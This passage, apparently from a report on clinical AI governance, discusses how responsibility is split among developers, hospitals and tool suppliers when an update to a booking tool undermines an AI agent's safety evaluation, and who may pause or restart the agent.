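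Under some proposals, hospitals would set broader triggers themselves. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a reassessment, in proportion to the change, whenever there is a new version, an altered data feed, a new device, a shift in patients or a redesigned workflow. The booking tool's update would count as a workflow change, and the hospital could reassess only the bookings.

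### Who knows what, and who should act?

No single organisation has all the information needed to decide whether a safety evaluation still applies.

| Party | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | Which conditions its evaluation covered | What has changed at a particular hospital |
| Hospital | Its own patients, staff, permissions and outcomes | The details of the developer's evaluation |
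| Owner of the booking tool | What an update will change, and when | That an agent depends on the old behaviour |

The hypothetical hospital ran its own test, so it knows more than a hospital that relies on a developer's report. But it still learns of an update only if the supplier announces it or a check fails. A similar split between Anthropic and the firm that built its cybersecurity exercises was part of the reason neither knew the models had internet access.

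Sharing information would help, but Rao and colleagues found that logs may contain personal data, customer contracts may forbid sharing them, and companies have little incentive to publicise their own incidents. Workshop participants still disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor a system, who should fix a problem and what should trigger a new evaluation.

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum", meaning that organisations haven't clearly assigned the duties or don't carry them out, not that no law applies. Agyei separates legal liability from professional accountability, the hospital's internal governance and regulatory oversight. The distinction matters because somebody has to switch off the agent's booking permission as soon as the departure is found, whereas a court can decide years later who should pay for an injury.

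The American Medical Association argues that developers, the organisations that deploy clinical AI and physicians each have distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. It says physicians shouldn't have to stand between the AI and the patient when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The association has an interest in limiting its members' liability, but the case of the booking tool supports its argument, because a doctor who reads a correct referral letter can't see that the patient never received an appointment.

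Proposals for hospital governance put more of the duty on the hospital. In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, vendors may supply documentation and updates, but the hospital remains responsible for authorising and overseeing the system, and should name an accountable clinical owner and keep its own record of which version is running. This makes sense for conditions that only the hospital can see. It works less well for a small hospital that can't test every update, or for a change that the vendor doesn't disclose.

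The EU AI Act divides the duty to act between the provider and the organisation that uses the system, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends spelling out the division in purchasing contracts. Waymo is an unusually simple case because it both develops and operates its cars, so it could diagnose the backlog and change the software itself. The Partnership on AI report, which had contributors from OpenAI and Microsoft, calls for more regulatory guidance on failure detection but doesn't state those companies' positions on who should be responsible.

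Each duty could reasonably go to whoever can carry it out most easily. The developer would list the conditions its evaluation covered, including what the agent could not do. The tool's owner would give notice before changing what the tool does, even if old requests still work. The hospital would compare each notice with the list, run its own checks in case a notice never came, and restrict the agent when something didn't match. A contract with the booking tool's supplier could require ten working days' notice and a way to restore the old version.

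The hospital also has to decide in advance who can act. Health Data Management distinguishes between the authority to override a system immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to decide that it is safe to restart. Any clerk who sees a booking go wrong should be able to pause the agent, since a mistaken pause adds a few hours of work. The person who restarts it should have seen the results of the new tests and shouldn't be acting just because of pressure to clear the backlog.
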